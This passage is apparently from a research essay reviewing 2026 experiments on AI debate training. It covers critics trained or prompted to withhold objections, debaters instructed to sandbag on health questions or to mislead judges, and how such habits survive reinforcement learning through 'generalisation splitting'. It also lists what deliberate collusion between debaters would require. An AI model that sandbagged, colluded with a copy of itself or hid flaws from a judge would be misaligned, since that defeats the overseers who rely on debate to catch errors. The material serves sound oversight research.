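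A critic can overlook a flaw through an honest mistake, as happened in one debate. The task was to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s, or report that none exists. The proposer's program wrongly accepted values of s as low as n. The critic tested n = 2 and s = 2, wrote that the expected answer was "yes", and recorded that the program had passed. The answer should have been "no", because a tree with two nodes has subtrees of sizes 2 and 1, which add up to 3. The critic had chosen an input that exposed the flaw, but repeated the proposer's mistake when deciding the expected answer. Elasky and colleagues report that the critic later argued from the correct minimum and the judge rejected the program. If the debate had ended after that test, a reader could easily have suspected the critic of covering for the proposer.

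Critics also sometimes reported flaws that didn't exist. In one puzzle, a critic worked out the same row of the grid as the proposer, but misread the proposer's row and objected to a number that wasn't in it. It repeated the objection after the proposer quoted the row back. So a mismatch between what a critic has worked out and what it reports can be a simple error.

The incentives in these debates did little to discourage agreement. The prompt for the programming debates described a collaborative review in which both debaters win if the solution is right and the critic agrees, and both can lose if the critic misses an error. This reward is not constant-sum, so if the judge decides who wins, a critic can do well by endorsing a wrong answer that the judge is likely to accept. The critics still rejected between 47% and 78% of wrong answers, but this is limited reassurance because they had no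 outside motive to accept wrong answers and no one trained them on these rewards.

Withheld criticism could do harm in this setting because the judge did much worse when the critic was wrong. According to the team's post, the Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Some of the drop must come from harder problems, since a capable critic is more often wrong on those. But the post also suggests that judges probably accepted much of what critics told them without checking it, whereas the paper describes careful checking.

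### Asking the same model twice

A more direct test would ask the critic the out-of-debate question suggested earlier about many wrong solutions, and compare its answers with what it says about the same solutions in debates. The test would look for cases where the critic recognises the error outside the debate but endorses the solution inside it.

Some of these cases will arise by chance, because models are inconsistent. Suppose a critic recognises 80% of wrong solutions in each setting, independently and without holding back. It will catch the error only outside the debate in 16% of cases, and only inside it in another 16%. The evidence of withholding is the difference between these two figures. If the critic suppressed a tenth of its objections in debates, the figures would become 22.4% and 14.4%, a difference of eight points.

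The larger Qwen pairing produced about 260 wrong programs, just enough to detect a difference of that size. Detecting a habit confined to one subject would require about as many wrong solutions on that subject alone. A positive result would still not establish the motive, since politeness inside debates would produce the same difference.

A model that sandbags in both settings would pass this test. Training a separate copy on true labels to classify solutions, as Kenton and colleagues did, would make sandbagging harder, because the copy would lose reward whenever it concealed an error. Researchers could compare its classifications with the debate critic's statements about the same solutions. The copy might learn to recognise errors that the original critic had missed, so the comparison would be fairest if the training run were very short. The method needs solutions that people already know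 to be wrong, so it can't directly test the critic on flaws that nobody else has found.

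## A critic trained to let false health answers pass

For the first of the two experiments in their September 2026 post, Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained a critic to go easy on false answers about health, so they knew it was holding back. A model deliberately given a bad behaviour so that researchers can study it is called a model organism. The team then measured how quickly reinforcement learning removed this behaviour, and whether a weaker judge slowed the removal.

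### How the critic got its habit

Each debate had one round. A proposer with fixed weights answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test that covers dozens of subjects. It lied on a randomly chosen half of the questions and told the truth on the rest. The critic, Meta's small open model Llama 3.1 8B, then agreed or disagreed with each answer.

The researchers told the original model to be uncritical of claims about health and collected its replies. They then fine-tuned the model on those replies without the instruction, which taught it to defer on health questions without being told to. It remained a capable critic on other subjects. Unlike the model organisms of Jang and colleagues, it was not trained to reason about evaluations, so its behavior is more like bias than scheming.

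The filter described earlier limited the experiment to questions that the model had answered correctly on its own. Even so, the model objected to only 56% of the false health answers before the fine-tuning, and to only 8% afterward. Before the fine-tuning, it may have accepted the other 44% because it found the proposer convincing, or because it had guessed right when it answered alone. Either way, a test that compared its own answers with its verdicts in debate would have suggested that it was holding back before anyone had trained it to.

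### What an objection is worth

The critic earned 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, with one exception. When it agreed with a false health answer, the judge penalised it with probability c and otherwise gave it 1 by mistake. Brown and colleagues call c the strength of the judge. Objecting to a health lie always earned 1, while deferring to it earned 1 − c on average. The advantage of objecting was therefore:

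1 − (1 − c) = c

| Judge strength, c | Average reward for deferring to a health lie | Advantage of objecting | Average reward for agreeing with every health answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 |

The last column takes into account that half of the proposer's answers were true. With the weakest judge, a critic that agreed with everything the proposer said about health would earn 95% of the maximum reward. A developer who looked only at the reward could easily mistake it for a good critic. A critic that objected to everything would earn only 0.5, so the critic had to judge each answer.

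Honesty pays best under all four judges. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this should mean for training with random errors in the reward. They define J as the probability that a good reply earns a reward minus the probability that a bad one does. For health lies in this experiment, J equals c. If p is the critic's probability of deferring on a question, their theory gives the rate at which p changes as:

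−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

Here η sets the speed of learning and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as J is positive and the critic sometimes objects, p keeps falling, so even the weakest judge should eventually remove the habit, though it should take much longer. According to the formula, raising detection from 8% to 50% takes about seven times as long with c = 0.1 as with a perfect judge. This estimate is rough because the formula treats one question at a time and assumes a slightly different training algorithm.

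### Slow recovery under a perfect judge

Training lasted 6,380 steps, or 20 passes through the questions. For comparison, the researchers also trained the original model, which did not have the habit, under each judge.

Under the perfect judge, the original model levelled off at detecting about 90% of false health answers, long before the end of the run. The critic trained to let these answers pass needed roughly four-fifths of the run to return to the original model's starting level. In the last three checks, it detected 58%, 64% and 74% of them. Brown and colleagues conclude that it was recovering slowly and had not reached its limit. Each check used only about 54 false answers, so the rise from 58% to 74% amounts to about nine answers, but the overall climb from 8% is far too large to be chance.

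The slowness is surprising because the critic still objected 8% of the time at the start. If each critique had an independent 8% chance of objecting, about 49% of groups of eight would contain at least one objection, compared with 0.8% for the earlier critic, which objected once in a thousand attempts. However, the 8% is an average over questions. The critic may have objected reliably to a few lies and never to the others, in which case training had no objections to reinforce on most health questions. Sampling many verdicts on each question before training would show whether this happened.

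The gap between the two critics widened steadily as the judge got weaker, but two things could explain this even if the habit didn't make the critic unusually sensitive to weak judges. The original model finished learning early under the perfect judge, so it had spare training time when a weaker judge slowed it down, while the critic with the habit had none. The critic with the habit also started with a weaker push toward objecting, since the factor q(1 − q) from the earlier formula is 0.07 at its detection rate of 8%, compared with 0.25 at the original model's 56%.

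Training on other subjects also did not make up for a judge that was weak on health. The judges scored the other subjects perfectly in every run, so if learning to catch lies about history or physics had been enough to teach the critic to catch lies about health, the judge's accuracy on health would hardly have mattered.

Kenton and colleagues also saw slower training with a less accurate judge in their mathematics debates, where nobody had taught the critic to hold back. This makes it believable that a weaker judge slows training, but it is less certain that delay is the only effect. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, found that random errors mostly slow learning but can also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed. In one of those studies, Llama 3.1 8B, the model used here as the critic, collapsed when the experimenters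 flipped 30% of the rewards. J was still 0.4, so in theory this should only have delayed learning. Brown and colleagues' weaker judges might have removed the habit with more training, but their experiment can't show whether they would have.

### Real models as judges

A judge that errs at random is easy to control but artificial, so the researchers repeated the training with two real models as judges, Qwen2.5-3B, which is smaller than the critic, and Llama 3.3 70B, which is much larger. They measured how often each judge caught the critic deferring to a health lie and compared the results of training with those from an artificial judge of the same strength. The real judges had much the same effect as weak artificial ones, but the critic recovered slightly less with the real judges.

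Brown and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that a real judge repeatedly makes mistakes on the same questions. A judge that always penalises deference on half of the health questions and never on the other half has an average strength of 0.5, the same as a coin toss. But on the second half, the critic earns 1 whether it defers or objects, so it can learn to object there only by carrying over what it learned from the first half. In follow-up work still in progress, the team removed the randomness by using a judge that never penalises a fixed set of cases, which also delayed recovery.

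Some evidence suggests that automatic checkers repeat mistakes of this kind. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, studied simple programs that check mathematical answers. When a program scored eight answers to the same question, its errors had a correlation of 0.53, so the eight scores gave less information than two independent scores would. Some of this correlation may only reflect how hard each question was, and language models may err differently from these text-matching programs.

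A checker's repeated errors can derail learning as well as delay it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a checker that wrongly approved any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", the models learned to write code-like text followed by an arbitrary number, and their real accuracy fell almost to zero. When it was "Certainly", they mostly kept doing the arithmetic properly, but their accuracy stopped rising too soon. The checker's average error rate before training did not predict which would happen. A judge's average catch rate is therefore not enough to predict how well it will correct a lenient critic, even though the two real judges in the health-answer experiment stayed close to their artificial counterparts.

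None of the artificial judges ever rejected a correct objection, but judges in real debates do. If a judge accepts a valid objection with probability a, the advantage of objecting is:

a − (1 − c)

With a = 0.85 and c = 0.1, the advantage is −0.05, and training would make the critic more deferential. Rad and colleagues predict this reversal when J is negative. Brown and colleagues' artificial judges could weaken the correction but not reverse it, so their results don't cover judges poor enough to reward silence over honesty.

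### A weaker penalty or a noisier one

Lowering c reduces the average penalty for deferring, but it also changes how random the penalty is. The variance of the reward for deferring is c(1 − c), which is 0 for the perfect judge, 0.25 at c = 0.5, 0.21 at 0.3 and 0.09 at 0.1. The variance peaks at 0.5, but the gap between the critics kept widening as the judge got weaker. Brown and colleagues think the smaller average penalty probably caused most of the widening, but say the experiment doesn't establish this.

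The results fit the other explanation, noise, about as well. Learning depends on how large the noise is relative to the advantage it obscures. The standard deviation of the reward for deferring equals the advantage at c = 0.5, and is about 1.5 times as large at 0.3 and three times as large at 0.1. By this measure, the noise problem also gets steadily worse as the judge weakens. Rad and colleagues' theory doesn't separate the two causes either, because a random false approval in their model both lowers J and adds noise.

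A judge that always gave 1 − c for deferring would impose the same average penalty without any noise. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't run this comparison. Without it, the experiment can't show that noisy rewards make exploration hacking easier, but they cite it as evidence for that claim in their conceptual post.

The training algorithm may have added a third difference between the judges, which may explain some of the perfect judge's lead. Brown and colleagues used the algorithm from *NGRPO* (2025), the variant described earlier that also discourages the sampled replies when a whole group fails. Under the perfect judge, every group in which the critic only deferred to a lie scored all zeros, so the algorithm discouraged those replies. At c = 0.5, only about 0.4% of such groups would score all zeros if each contained eight critiques, and at c = 0.1 practically none would.

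### One learner and no partner

The experiment shows that leniency can persist through a long period of training that penalises it. Because the researchers deliberately trained the critic to be lenient, the result doesn't explain how such leniency would otherwise arise. Apart from the reward, the critic had no evident incentive to let false health answers pass.

The experiment also doesn't show collusion. The proposer lied at random, received no reward and could not learn, so it could not learn to place errors where the critic would stay silent. If both had been learning, a critic that began to object would also have taught the proposer to stop lying. The critic's habit of staying silent might then have disappeared faster, or there might have been fewer occasions to correct it.

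Full debate training might also remove this habit faster because a constant-sum reward penalises all agreement, as in the DeepMind experiment. Here, the critic earned full marks for agreeing with true health answers, so it had to learn which answers to reject, which is harder than learning to attack everything. But it only had to give a verdict, which Kenton and colleagues' critics learned to do much faster than they learned to persuade a judge.

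Supervised training may quickly remove a habit that reinforcement learning removes slowly. Jang and colleagues found that supervised training on ordinary examples of good work soon restored the abilities that their model organisms were suppressing. Developers could likewise try training a lenient critic on good critiques of false health answers, if they have answers whose errors they already know.

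## Pairs of debaters instructed to mislead or underperform

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to collusion than the one with the critic trained to let false health answers pass, because that critic had no partner. In both, the researchers instructed a pair of debaters to do badly, then trained the pair on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues told debaters to lead the judge to wrong verdicts in mathematics, and after training the proposer was about as accurate as it would have been without the instruction. Brown and colleagues told debaters to sandbag on health questions, and accuracy recovered slowly.

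### A proposer told to be wrong

Kenton and colleagues kept the models, problems and rewards from their main experiment and changed the prompts for the proposer and critic but not the judge. They told the proposer to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. They told the critic to lead the judge to the wrong conclusion, which meant vouching for a wrong solution and attacking a right one.

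The team tested a proposer given the misleading prompt, first on its own and then with an ordinary critic. They ran both tests with the normal judge and again with the weakened judge, which could not reason at length. They also gave the critic the misleading prompt, but only with the weakened judge.

At first the proposer obeyed, and its accuracy was far below normal. It made unexplained leaps and gave final answers that its own working didn't support. Sometimes it revealed the instruction in its text, as in "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer".

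In one example from early in training, the problem asks for the smallest whole number n such that n, its square root, its cube root and so on up to its eighth root are all different after rounding down. The proposer tries a method, finds that it fails in every case it checks, and answers 1024 anyway. The correct answer is 4096; 1024 fails because its seventh and eighth roots both round down to 2. The judge, which has no critique to read, at one point writes that 1024 is the known answer to this competition problem, but then recalculates the eighth root and rejects the solution.

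The prompt asked for a subtle error in otherwise careful work, but this solution reads like that of a student who ran out of ideas and guessed. Someone who didn't know about the prompt would have no reason to suspect sandbagging.

Training restored the proposer's accuracy to about the same peak as with the ordinary prompts. Late in training, its solutions looked just like those of a proposer that had never received the misleading prompt. Kenton and colleagues suggest that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was the easier way to win.

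The proposer also recovered without a critic, so the judge's votes were enough to override the instruction. Its recovery alone is therefore not evidence that an opponent's criticism caused it. With the weakened judge and no critic, the proposer spent about the first 20% of training learning to disregard the prompt before it began to exploit the judge. Debate still had its advantages from the main experiment.

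### A critic told to vouch for errors

When both debaters had misleading prompts, they met the definition of collusion whenever the proposer answered wrongly, because both were trying to get the judge to accept a false answer. They had not agreed to do this, and neither prompt mentioned a partner. The proposer's prompt even included a warning that a critic might look for its errors.

Early in training, the misled critic was vague and quibbled over the wording of the problem. It often missed blatant errors or conceded to openly flawed mathematics. A critic that was holding back should behave this way, and the experimenters knew that this one had a reason to. It is less clear how much of this behavior the instruction caused, because critics with ordinary prompts also conceded often at this stage and the paper gives no counts for either group.

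The two halves of the critic's instruction had opposite effects on its reward. Suppose the judge accepts a wrong solution with probability 0.8 if the critic vouches for it and 0.3 if the critic exposes the error. Suppose it accepts a correct solution with probability 0.9 if the critic confirms it and 0.6 if the critic invents a flaw. (All four figures are illustrative.)

| Proposer's solution | Critic's instruction | Reward for obeying | Reward for doing the opposite |
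|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Vouch for it | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Correct | Invent a flaw | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Training should therefore have discouraged the critic from vouching for errors and encouraged it to invent them. Late in training, the misled critic did make up arithmetic errors and bluff often, and the weakened judge believed it. Kenton and colleagues report that training didn't correct this. Nothing in the reward would have corrected it, since critics with ordinary prompts also learned to bluff this judge.

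The paper's conclusion that reward overrides prompted misalignment is thus well supported for the proposer but not for the critic. The critic was told to collude by vouching for wrong answers, and the paper doesn't report how often it still did so at the end. As the proposer improved, the critic also saw fewer wrong answers to vouch for and more correct ones, which it was told to attack. This made it the proposer's opponent again. The two shared an aim only while the proposer answered wrongly, so the experiment couldn't show whether an established partnership would survive.

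The team could easily measure how the critic's vouching changed during training. They could give saved versions from each stage the same wrong solutions, keep the misleading prompt in place, and count how many each version endorses.

The proposer's recovery in this condition is still encouraging, because an obedient critic could have reversed the proposer's incentives. With the figures above, a proposer facing a fully obedient critic earns 0.8 for a wrong answer and only 0.6 for a correct one. If the critic vouches for a fraction v of wrong answers and exposes the rest, a wrong answer earns:

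0.3 + 0.5v

Correct answers earn more only if v is below 0.6. In the experiment, accuracy rose until it was about as high as in debates with ordinary prompts, so correct answers presumably earned more than wrong ones for most of training. Either the critic vouched too rarely or too clumsily, or the judge discounted what it wrote.

The judge's verdicts were less accurate when both debaters were prompted to mislead. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the invented flaws, which would make the judge reject more correct solutions. Successful vouching would instead make it accept more wrong ones. Counting the two kinds of error separately would show whether any vouching succeeded.

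The weakened judge made the test hard in one respect, because it depended on two debaters who were both trying to mislead it. But that dependence also made bluffing more likely to work. The normal judge would probably have been harder to mislead with endorsements or invented flaws, and the critic might have ended up more honest. Without a run using the normal judge, or one that paired a misled critic with an ordinary proposer, it is hard to tell how much the critic's prompt mattered.

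### Sandbagging on one question in seven

Brown and colleagues limited the instruction to one subject. Both debaters were Qwen3-30B, and the questions came from MMLU, the multiple-choice test used in their first experiment. Before the debates, they fine-tuned the model to answer every question wrongly, with convincing reasoning that didn't reveal the intention. They then prompted both debaters to pick one fixed option on health and medical questions, whatever the right answer was, and to answer everything else normally. In some runs they gave this as a plain instruction, and in others as part of playing a covertly misaligned AI.

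Lowering the model's accuracy on all subjects, not just health, the one being studied, gave the team a comparison within each run. If accuracy did not recover on any subject, the training was ineffective. If it recovered on every subject except health, the sandbagging had apparently persisted despite effective training.

In each debate, the critic responded to the proposer's answer and named the answer it preferred. In longer debates, both read the debate so far and could keep or change their answers, and they were free to agree. The rewards were zero-sum. The judge was either a simple check against the answer key or a Qwen3 model, and several sizes of Qwen3 were used to represent different levels of ability.

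Training lasted 256 steps of 128 debates each. About 14% of the debates were on health questions, which came to 18 per step and roughly 4,600 in all. Every five steps, the team measured accuracy on new questions, half of them about health.

The proposer's accuracy climbed back toward the original model's on other subjects but rose much more slowly on health. Longer debates reduced the recovery a little on ordinary questions and considerably more on health questions. Each curve averages eight runs, covering four judges and the two wordings of the instruction.

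The debaters were bad at exploration hacking, although it had appeared successful. They often revealed why they had chosen a wrong answer, and the judges noticed. To check this on a large scale, the team had a language model label features of the transcripts without being told about the sandbagging instruction, then compared the labels with the rewards. Brown and colleagues explain in their companion post that revealing these reasons lowered the debaters' reward, and that choosing the option named in the instruction was associated with heavier penalties than choosing other wrong answers. The debaters also followed the instruction less and less as training went on. This did not explain why health accuracy rose so slowly when the judges were penalising the sandbagging and training was reducing it.

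### The agreement test

One early hypothesis was that longer debates slowed the recovery because the debaters were colluding. Each additional round would give them another chance to settle on the prescribed answer and to push the judge to penalise whichever of them had not committed to it first. A footnote in the companion post describes how such collusion might succeed. One debater leaves its partner's wrong answer unchallenged and gives a convincing reason to accept it, the judge gives both debaters a score of zero, and training has nothing to correct.

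If the debaters had been colluding in this way, they should have agreed more often about health than about other subjects. They agreed less often, so Brown and colleagues considered collusion ruled out.

The test is quite good at detecting the kind of collusion it was designed to find. Because the prompt named a single option, two debaters that both obeyed would have agreed even without trying to cooperate. Low agreement therefore means that at least one of them often disobeyed. The test is less convincing for collusion in general, partly because agreement depends on accuracy.

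Suppose each debater is right with probability p, independently of the other, and spreads its mistakes evenly over three wrong options. The two then agree with probability:

p² + (1 − p)²/3

Two debaters who are each 80% accurate agree on 65% of questions. At 40% accuracy, they agree on only 28%, because they can choose different wrong answers. Accuracy was lower on health questions, so agreement on them should have been lower even without collusion.

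This could hide a fair amount of collusion. If a pair settled on the same wrong answer for a fifth of the health questions and were 40% accurate on the rest, it would agree on 42% of all health questions, still well below the 65% for subjects on which it is 80% accurate. Its overall accuracy on health would be 32%, and two independent debaters with that accuracy would agree on only 26%. Comparing the pair with independent debaters of equal accuracy would therefore reveal collusion that the simple comparison misses.

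Real debaters share weights and read each other's answers, so they would agree more often than the formula predicts. Accuracy on ordinary questions also started near the level of guessing, so at some earlier point in training it matched the later accuracy on health questions. It would be fairer to compare the debaters' later agreement on health questions with their agreement on ordinary questions at that earlier point.

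Debaters can also disagree while holding back their criticism of each other. Suppose the right answer is D and the proposer defends A. The critic could name C, in which case both are wrong and the judge never sees an argument for D. Or it could name D but argue for it weakly and not point out the mistake in the proposer's argument. The second case would count as a disagreement in which the critic was right. If the judge then sided with the proposer, the critic would have helped the wrong answer win without affecting the agreement rate or the critic's accuracy.

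An experimenter could check for weak arguments by taking health debates in which the critic named the right answer and having the same model, without the sandbagging instruction, write a new argument for that answer. If judges found the new arguments much more persuasive, the original critic was probably holding back. The experimenter could separately count the debates in which neither side named the right answer.

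Two of the experiment's other results make weak arguing an unlikely explanation for the slow recovery. First, the choice of judge had little effect on the recovery. Weak arguments can't sway a judge that checks answers against a key, so they should have slowed recovery only with the language-model judges. The second result, which comes from changing the mix of training questions, is better evidence against collusion than the agreement rate.

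### When practice on one subject stops helping another

The team varied the share of health questions in training and ran each mixture with and without the sandbagging instruction.

| Share of health questions | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| None | Health accuracy barely rises | Health recovers almost as well as other subjects |
| About 14% | Health recovers much more slowly than other subjects | Both recover quickly |
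| 50% | Both recover at the same, slower rate | Both recover quickly |

The health gap closed when health made up half of the questions. If the debaters had been protecting their health answers effectively, health should still have lagged. A colluding pair might have slipped more often with more practice, but it would be a strange coincidence if those slips made the two rates equal.

The first row gives the clearest clue to the cause. Without the instruction, a model that practised answering history or physics questions correctly also began to answer health questions correctly. With the instruction, the same practice hardly helped. Brown and colleagues call this loss of transfer "generalisation splitting". Accuracy on health questions recovered slowly because the debaters had to learn them separately and saw few of them.

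Over all of training, the debaters saw only about as many health questions as they had seen ordinary questions by step 42. If the split were complete, with no transfer between subjects, and the subjects were equally hard to learn, health accuracy at the end of training should match ordinary accuracy at about step 42. Plotting accuracy against the number of questions seen on the same subject would show how much transfer remained.

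Brown and colleagues describe a mechanism in which the model reasons differently on ordinary and health questions. It works directly toward an answer on ordinary questions, but on health questions it first thinks about the instruction to underperform. Training on ordinary questions makes correct answers more likely after ordinary reasoning. It has little effect on answers that follow reasoning about sandbagging, because the model has had hardly any practice at answering correctly after such reasoning. The model can therefore keep giving wrong answers even when its attempt to sandbag is inept.

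In a further test, debaters asked a targeted question had to write a haiku and then answer normally, and this didn't produce the same split. The researchers suspect that the split appears only when the intervening thought bears on the answer, as a plan to sandbag does. They haven't found a precise way to state or test this condition.

The closest precedent the researchers know of is the 2024 paper *Sleeper Agents*, in which a model kept a hidden behaviour through safety training that never included its trigger. In the debate experiment, by contrast, the prompt alone caused the split, which disappeared when the researchers removed the instruction. They also argue that transfer is lost in both directions. The related proposal *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* treats a language model as a mixture of policies that apply under different conditions. Training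 may then change which policy the model expresses without changing the policies themselves. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) also addresses the gap between the tasks developers train on and those a model meets in use.

In a footnote, Brown and colleagues also raise the possibility that practice on other subjects may have improved the model's ability to answer health questions, but that the instruction kept the improvement from showing. They suggest calling this generalisation suppression and have not explored it. Removing the instruction from a trained model and asking it health questions would help to distinguish this from a failure to transfer. If the model immediately answered well, the transfer had taken place and the instruction had been hiding it.

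The effect of longer debates also remains partly unexplained. Brown and colleagues propose that longer transcripts make health debates and ordinary debates less alike, so even less carries over. Their comparison of mixtures explains why health lagged behind, but not why it lagged further in longer debates, because each line averages two debate lengths. Rewards that arrive only after many turns could explain the small slowdown on ordinary questions, but the researchers doubt they fully explain the larger one on health. Running the half-and-half mixture separately at each length would help, since splitting predicts that the gap should close at every length.

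This mechanism is a problem for debate training even if no debater colludes. If a critic thinks about holding back on one subject, debates about other subjects may not teach it to stop, however well it does in them. Increasing the share of health questions worked here because the researchers had chosen the subject themselves. They don't consider this a realistic remedy, since a developer usually wouldn't know which subject to add.

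### Why one instruction faded faster

The two experiments differed in several ways, and no one has run both on the same model and task, so any explanation of why their results differ is inference.

| | Kenton and colleagues | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the instruction | All | About 14% |
| Task | Competition mathematics | Multiple-choice questions |
| Debater | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B |
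| Training before the debates | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning to answer wrongly |
| Weights trained | All | A small set of added weights |
| Main result | Peak accuracy close to normal | Slow recovery on health |

The most plausible explanation is the share of questions on which the prompt conflicted with the reward. In the mathematics experiment, they conflicted on every problem, so each problem was a chance for the proposer to learn to ignore the prompt. In the health experiment, the instruction told the debaters to answer normally on 86% of questions, where following it was also the way to win. Training may therefore have rewarded obedience overall while penalising it on health questions. The mathematics proposer also had the same instruction on every problem, so its learning was not split between two groups of problems.

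The results from the half-and-half mixture support this, since performance on health questions caught up once they made up more of the training. Two further experiments would test it more directly. Kenton and colleagues could give the misleading prompt on only one kind of problem, such as geometry, and see whether accuracy on geometry lagged. Brown and colleagues could train on health questions alone, which should produce a quick recovery even with the instruction in place.

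The tasks may also matter. A mathematics proposer that gives a wrong answer must invent a derivation to support it, and the judge may find the flaw. Naming a fixed option takes no skill, although defending it does. The mathematics debaters also received a graded reward from eight votes. In the companion post, Brown and colleagues note that the models built by Jang and colleagues resisted training more easily when each problem had a single test than when it had several. The Qwen model, unlike the Gemini model, also had to unlearn its earlier training to answer wrongly. This may have slowed the recovery overall, but it can't explain the gap between subjects, since that training covered all of them and the gap disappeared without the instruction.

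The two results may also conflict less than they appear to. Kenton and colleagues emphasise the peak accuracy the proposer eventually reached, while Brown and colleagues compare how fast debaters improved on two groups of questions within 256 steps. A slow but complete recovery would count as a success by the first measure but would be a warning sign by the second. As training went on, debaters in both experiments followed the instruction to answer wrongly less and less often, and the health debaters might have caught up if training had run longer.

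## Why weak debaters make the evidence limited

Brown and colleagues told debaters to sandbag on health questions, but the debaters often revealed their reasons and the judges penalised them for it. A model that colluded on its own initiative would have to hide its reasons far better, and it would need a motive that didn't come from its prompt.

### What deliberate collusion requires

Collusion that survives training has at least five requirements:

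1. The debaters have an aim that matters more to them than the reward they give up.
2. Each debater can tell that the other shares this aim.
3. The critic recognises which flaws to leave alone.
4. It leaves them alone almost every time.
5. The judge doesn't notice.

Jang and colleagues similarly break down the abilities a single model needs to resist its own training, each of which presupposes the one before. The model has to know that it is in training, tend to reason strategically, find a workable plan, act on it, and keep doing so while being rewarded for different behavior. A debater that colludes needs all of these abilities and a willing partner.

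No debate experiment has tested a model that plausibly had an aim of its own to protect. Brown and colleagues supplied a substitute aim through fine-tuning or a prompt. Kenton and colleagues also used a prompt, and left tests against learned misbehaviour for future work. An instruction is a poor substitute for an aim, because when a debater abandons it to earn more reward, we learn only that the instruction had less influence than the reward.

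In self-play, both debaters have the same weights and so share any aims those weights contain, but none of the teams reports testing whether a debater knew it was facing a copy of itself. The health experiment came closest to giving debaters a known partner, since Brown and colleagues describe the debaters as prompted to lie and collude. That prompt gave the debaters a shared aim, whereas a model with a secret aim would have to infer from what it knew about its opponent that the opponent shared it.

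The models in the health experiments could probably recognise when to hold back, because the trigger was obvious. A real colluder would face a harder task, such as working out which of twenty bugs in a program might later help a copy of itself escape. Brown and colleagues expect more mistakes when it is unclear whether the trigger applies. Even "health" has borderline cases, such as a question about the chemistry of an anaesthetic.

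Holding back consistently is very difficult. Over the roughly 4,600 debates in the health experiment, a critic that held back 99% of the time would have slipped about 46 times. To have an even chance of never slipping, it would need an average rate of about one slip in 6,600 debates. It wouldn't need to be quite that reliable, since a single slip changes the weights only a little, but the debaters fell far short of this standard. Outside debate, Jang and colleagues' model organisms did resist reinforcement learning, but the researchers had trained them to do so.

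Some debaters could mislead a judge. The critics in Kenton and colleagues' study successfully bluffed the weakened judge, but they did it to win debates, not to keep a flaw hidden. Nobody has shown a debater using the same skill to hide that it was holding back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could presumably write a mild critique that looks sincere, but Arcadia Alignment turned off its reasoning to save money, so it couldn't plan one privately.

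### The models that have debated

| Debater | Experiment | Trained on debate rewards? | Known reason to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Radhakrishnan | Yes | None |
| Llama 3 8B | Arnesen and colleagues | Yes | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Brown and colleagues | Yes | Fine-tuned habit |
| Qwen3-30B | Wells and colleagues | Yes | None |
| Qwen3-30B | Brown and colleagues | Yes | Instruction |
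| Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Kenton and colleagues | Yes | Instruction, in a side experiment |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini | Arcadia Alignment | No | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Elasky and colleagues | No | None |

The trained debaters are far weaker than the best models of December 2026. Even at its peak, Kenton and colleagues' proposer got about a quarter of its problems wrong, on a set that resembled questions from a secondary-school competition. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, one of the most difficult mathematics tests for AI. Claude Opus 4.5, a judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, had scored below 10% on that tier early in 2026.

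Fable 5 is no longer the leading model. In September, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gave its joint highest score of 53 to Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and both have since had successors. It gave 40 to Qwen3.8, an open model with 2.4 trillion parameters, 80 times as many as the Qwen model in the two self-play experiments. Parameter counts are only a rough guide to ability, but a gap this large makes it risky to assume that the newer models would debate the same way.

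Stronger models have appeared only in debates run without training the debaters, partly because of cost. Arcadia Alignment's fullest version of debate, which included rebuttals, needed about 52,500 debater calls per question and cost roughly $500 per question with Sonnet. Training is also harder for outside researchers, who can't freely change a closed model's weights. *When does debate help a weak judge?* leaves open what traits training would bring out in the debaters.

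The experiments therefore did not test strong debaters with a known reason to hold back, the case in which collusion is most plausible. The debaters that had such a reason were weak, and the strong ones were not trained on the verdicts. If Sonnet or Opus never colluded over a programming puzzle, that would be weak evidence about how they would behave in a debate where exposing a flaw meant losing something they valued.

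### Clumsy debaters and weak judges

Weak debaters may make debate training look more effective than it is. Brown and colleagues point out in their conceptual post that less capable agents slip more often, and that each slip gives training another chance to correct them. Frequent slips may therefore explain much of the debaters' growing disobedience in the health experiment. A skilled sandbagger would make far fewer slips for the same training to correct.

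Weak judges have the opposite effect on the results, because leniency lasts longer when the judge often fails to penalise it. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that judges in the less capable pairings made elementary arithmetic mistakes even when they checked the arguments. A developer with a better judge might remove the same leniency sooner.

These two distortions are unlikely to cancel out. In the earlier formula, the push toward speaking is proportional to the advantage of objecting multiplied by q(1 − q), where q is the chance that the critic objects. Compare a clumsy critic under a weak judge with a skilled one under a perfect judge:

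- clumsy critic, weak judge: 0.3 × 0.08 × 0.92 ≈ 0.022
- skilled critic, perfect judge: 1 × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.001

Training pushes the skilled critic about 22 times less strongly, even though its judge never errs. Replacing the weak judge with a perfect one strengthens the push at most about threefold, but a critic's slips can become rarer without limit. The existing experiments therefore probably overstate how well training works against deliberate collusion. They could easily understate how well it works against a thoughtless habit of leniency, since the habit would not necessarily be more ingrained in a stronger model, which might also learn from fewer examples.

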